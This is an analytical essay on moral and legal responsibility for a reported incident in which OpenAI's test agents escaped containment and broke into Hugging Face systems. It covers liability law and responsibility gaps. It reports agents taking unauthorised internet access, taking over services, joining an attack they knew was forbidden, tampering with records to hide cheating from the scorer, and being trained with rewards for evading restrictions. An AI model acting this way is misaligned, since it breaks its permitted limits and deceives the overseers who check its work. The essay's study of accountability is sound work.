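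OpenAI seems to have had a duty to wait on 7 July until it could watch its agents more closely. It says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Waiting would have had drawbacks, and staff had just repaired the weakness they knew about. The agents got out through another one, which nobody had known about. But OpenAI didn't have to foresee that particular weakness. By then its agents had already reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal service, so another escape was a real risk.

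It is harder to say which people at OpenAI had this duty. The staff on call on 27 June could have recommended stopping the test. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise in early July that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause or end such activity. If nobody clearly had that job before, the company may have had a duty that belonged to no particular employee. Whoever should have assigned the job would then have second-order responsibility, like the conference chair who never assigned the paper to a reviewer.

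OpenAI was passively responsible for the intrusion, because it would not have happened if OpenAI had not run the tests. To be knowingly responsible, OpenAI must also have known that it wasn't ruling out an intrusion. If it was convinced that its containment would hold, it was not knowingly responsible under the formula, and its overconfidence makes it less blameworthy.

A company could be said to know whatever any of its employees knows, or only what its decision-makers know. On the first view, OpenAI knew in May that agents were leaving one another messages, but hardly any large company could ever plead ignorance. On the second, OpenAI may still have been ignorant in July, but companies would gain from keeping bad news away from their leaders. We can avoid choosing by asking whether the company had a duty to pass warnings on to its decision-makers.

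Duties also limit who counts as responsible. If Hugging Face could have closed the only way in, it was passively responsible for the intrusion too. It may owe its own users good security, but it had no part in deciding how OpenAI ran its tests.

In later experiments, OpenAI gave the agents the instructions and software setup from its public products, and their tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100. If the same precautions had worked equally well in July, they would have removed over 99% of that risk. The results are preliminary. OpenAI had a reason to measure its models without all the usual safeguards, but that was no reason not to watch the agents closely.

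### Could the agents be to blame?

If the other agents would have continued anyway, no single agent could have prevented the intrusion. Each was then like one of two factories on a river, where the other factory's pollutant is enough to kill the fish. But an agent may still have been actively responsible for its own part, such as downloading private data, which it could have chosen not to do.

The reports disagree about what the agents knew. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. A month later, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was "out of scope and unethical" and joined it anyway. Their evidence is better, because they had about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote while reasoning. However, most of the records were too long for people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on other AI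 agents, which made a number of errors.

These AI readers also labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as carrying out an assignment from another agent, and 21 as trying to help the others. An agent could have several labels, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them carefully.

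Ramírez Abarca's condition on knowledge is modest, and many of the agents probably met it. At least a fifth of them showed an interest in tampering with their own records to hide their cheating from the scorer, which makes little sense unless they could tell permitted methods from forbidden ones. They also sought access to Hugging Face as a means to an end, so they seem to have met the condition on intention as well.

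If the agents also had a duty not to break in, they would deserve the highest degree of blame, but it isn't clear what blaming them would achieve. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and OpenAI has since locked away the research model. We normally blame somebody who can understand the complaint, answer it and act differently next time. Developers may be able to change a model's behaviour by retraining it, but they could do that without blaming it.

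To have a duty of the kind that can justify blame, an agent must at least be able to find out what the duty requires and adjust its conduct accordingly. Under Horty's definition, however, any agent with options and ranked outcomes has duties. Even the machine that places a coin at random would have a duty to choose the better side if we treated it as an agent and its options differed in value, but nobody would blame it for failing.

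OpenAI's agents partly pass this test. The task instructions allowed only one method, the agents understood this, and different general instructions made them far less likely to compromise infrastructure. We can say they had an assigned duty to stay within the task, much as the accountant's assistant may have a duty to file the tax return. But the company doesn't necessarily transfer its responsibility to the agents by assigning them the task.

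Training is a further reason to hold the company responsible. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes been rewarded in training for getting around restrictions, which reinforced the habit. The agents did not choose those rewards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but the actions were much closer to what the earlier rewards had encouraged.

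### Seven hundred agents or one?

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and some had the same task. This raises a problem for stit logic, which requires different agents' options to be independent.

Suppose Whiff and Poof are exact copies of one program, receive the same input and use no randomness. Then there is no history in which only one of them pushes its button, so they are not independent. We have to treat them as a single agent with two options, pushing both buttons for a value of 10 or leaving both alone for 6. Pushing dominates, so this agent has a duty to push, although Whiff and Poof had no such duty when they were independent.

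The agents in the intrusion were not so closely linked. They had different tasks, budgets and information. Of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues counted as active on the message board at the time, over 90%, but not all, joined the attack. One agent planned a risky experiment on the scorer to benefit the others, then called it off because the experiment might spoil its own result. Since copies could choose differently, it may be reasonable to model them as independent agents.

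But independence in this sense concerns only which combinations are possible, and copies may still be very likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a company has ten copies of a model check an action, and each misses a violation 10% of the time. All ten miss it once in ten billion cases if their errors are unrelated, but once in ten cases if they always err together. A company that multiplies the probabilities without checking whether the errors are related may greatly underestimate the risk.

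We should also be wary of dividing the blame among 700 culprits. OpenAI trained the research model and then ran many copies of it. Each additional copy increased the number of choices at m₁ but did not reduce OpenAI's part in the choice at m.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create responsibility gaps:

1. We may hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
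2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't always do this.
3. The machine itself isn't responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with the gap.

The first premise is the weak point. The owner of a tiger can't predict whom it will bite, but she can keep it locked up. Similarly, the company in our example can't predict what its agent will do at m₁, but it can prevent a break-in. OpenAI could not have predicted that its agents would attack Hugging Face in the way they did, but by July it had evidence that they looked for ways out of their environment.

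Another kind of responsibility gap is harder to dismiss. Suppose the company has good evidence that the risk of a break-in is only 1% and releases the agent as it is, but a break-in happens. The company is passively responsible for the break-in but hasn't failed in any duty, so by the bridge principle it isn't to blame. If the agent isn't to blame either, then nobody is to blame for the break-in.

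This can happen without AI, for instance when a well-maintained brake fails. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who believe in AI responsibility gaps need to explain when these gaps occur and why they should trouble us. His challenge seems fair here, because nobody should be blamed if everybody took reasonable care. The firm whose system the agent broke into needs an explanation and compensation, and it can receive both without anyone being to blame.

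In 2022 Maximilian Kiener argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm done by an AI system simply by taking responsibility for it, even after the event, much as they can give permission by consenting. But people may decline, so this does not ensure that somebody owes an explanation. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend the stricter view that the person who deploys an AI agent is answerable whether or not she is at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

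In their main example, the head of a research group lets an agent handle her correspondence. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, so she can't approve each reply without losing the benefit of using it. Instead she gives it rules and values, specifies when it must consult her, inspects the results, and revises her instructions. If the agent sends a confidential draft to a journalist, she owes her colleagues an answer, even if her instructions were sensible.

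This answerability is close to passive causal responsibility, since both depend on what somebody could have done beforehand. But it applies only to the person on whose behalf the agent acts, so it excludes bystanders who might also have intervened. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the Hugging Face case, the instructions were clear enough, but the agents didn't comply, and OpenAI didn't draw the right conclusions from the signs it had.

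Inspection may be the weakest part of the proposal. Wijk and colleagues had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. A person who has to ask another AI system what her agents did may be unable to give a good answer. Even a good answer does not repair the damage. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins describes OpenAI's first announcement as primarily public relations.

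Other proposals would hold the AI system itself legally responsible. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that we can assign particular rights and responsibilities to an AI system without settling whether it is conscious. They compare this to how the law treats corporations (citing Daniel Gervais and John Nay) and ships. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship that has caused damage and sell it to pay the claim if the owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize the money of an AI agent that pays its own server costs and has outlived its owner.

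Making agents themselves liable would be useful when they have no owner. It could do harm otherwise, because a company might set up its risky agents as separate legal entities with little money and leave the victims to sue those. In July the agents had an owner that had money and could take the model out of use, so there was no need to make the agents liable.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a related proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, based on medieval English law on animals. Owners would be accountable for their AI systems, as medieval owners were for their dogs. Regulators would treat dangerous systems without owners as "wolves" and keep them away from anything they could damage. The magazine presents the Hugging Face intrusion as a version of the wolf scenario, but it seems more like a dangerous dog that got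 loose.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later. Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that would identify an agent's owner and permissions, which could help provided the agents can't remove them.

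### Where the law stood in late 2026

In the United States, people harmed by an AI agent can already sue for negligence. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant who did not take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. In our example, the burden of the safeguards is 10 − 8 = 2 and the loss from a break-in is 10 − (−50) = 60. The company is therefore negligent if 2 < 60p, or p > 1/30, which is the same threshold as for its expected-value duty.

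Courts don't always use Hand's formula, and they ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, not just what the defendant believed. A claimant must also show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and caused her loss by breaching it. Neither expected value nor Hand's formula determines to whom the company owes care.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. That defence is the legal counterpart of Matthias's argument. The law doesn't make anyone liable automatically, because defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

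Criminal law is more demanding, because it often requires knowledge or intent. Hutchins points out that the laws against hacking make it an offence to hack a website knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. According to The Record, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, to change this. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would create both criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes different standards for those who run agents and those who build them:

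| Who | When they would be liable |
|---|---|
| Operators | They knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking |
| Developers | They knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place |

The developers' standard fits the two-choice model well because it concerns the choice at m, and "had reason to know" covers the company that didn't read its test results. The operators' standard is less clear, at least in this summary, because it seems to require that the agent be reckless. Recklessness normally means consciously disregarding a risk, so a prosecutor might have to prove something about the agent's state of mind. In Hawley's own account, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, users are liable if they deploy agents recklessly, which avoids this problem.

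Hawley has also defended a simpler principle, "if you break it, you pay for it". Read literally, it would make a company pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The bill is less strict, because it would not hold a developer with reasonable safeguards liable. If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents might be able to hack, since it was testing whether they could. The dispute would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable. Even if Congress passes the bill, the US Constitution forbids using it to punish anyone for what happened in July.

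The bill had not passed when the law firm Dickinson Wright discussed it in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article dated 9 November. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that a Senate hearing the day before the announcement ended without agreement on what to do next. At the hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail. If he is right, courts can't expect a reasonable company to have somebody watch every step, but they could still expect it to limit what its agents can access and to stop them when an alarm goes off.

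Another proposal would give duties to the agents themselves. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner released in June. Under the draft, shopping agents and similar assistants would owe consumers fiduciary duties, which would require them to act in the consumer's interest. Although these duties would nominally be the agent's, the company providing the agent would have to make sure it fulfilled them. If Amazon's assistant Alexa made purchases for a customer, for example, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served the customer's interests and not Amazon's.

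Some companies use contracts to pass responsibility to others. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. This clause may determine which of the two companies bears the cost in the end, but it generally doesn't bind an injured third party who never agreed to it.
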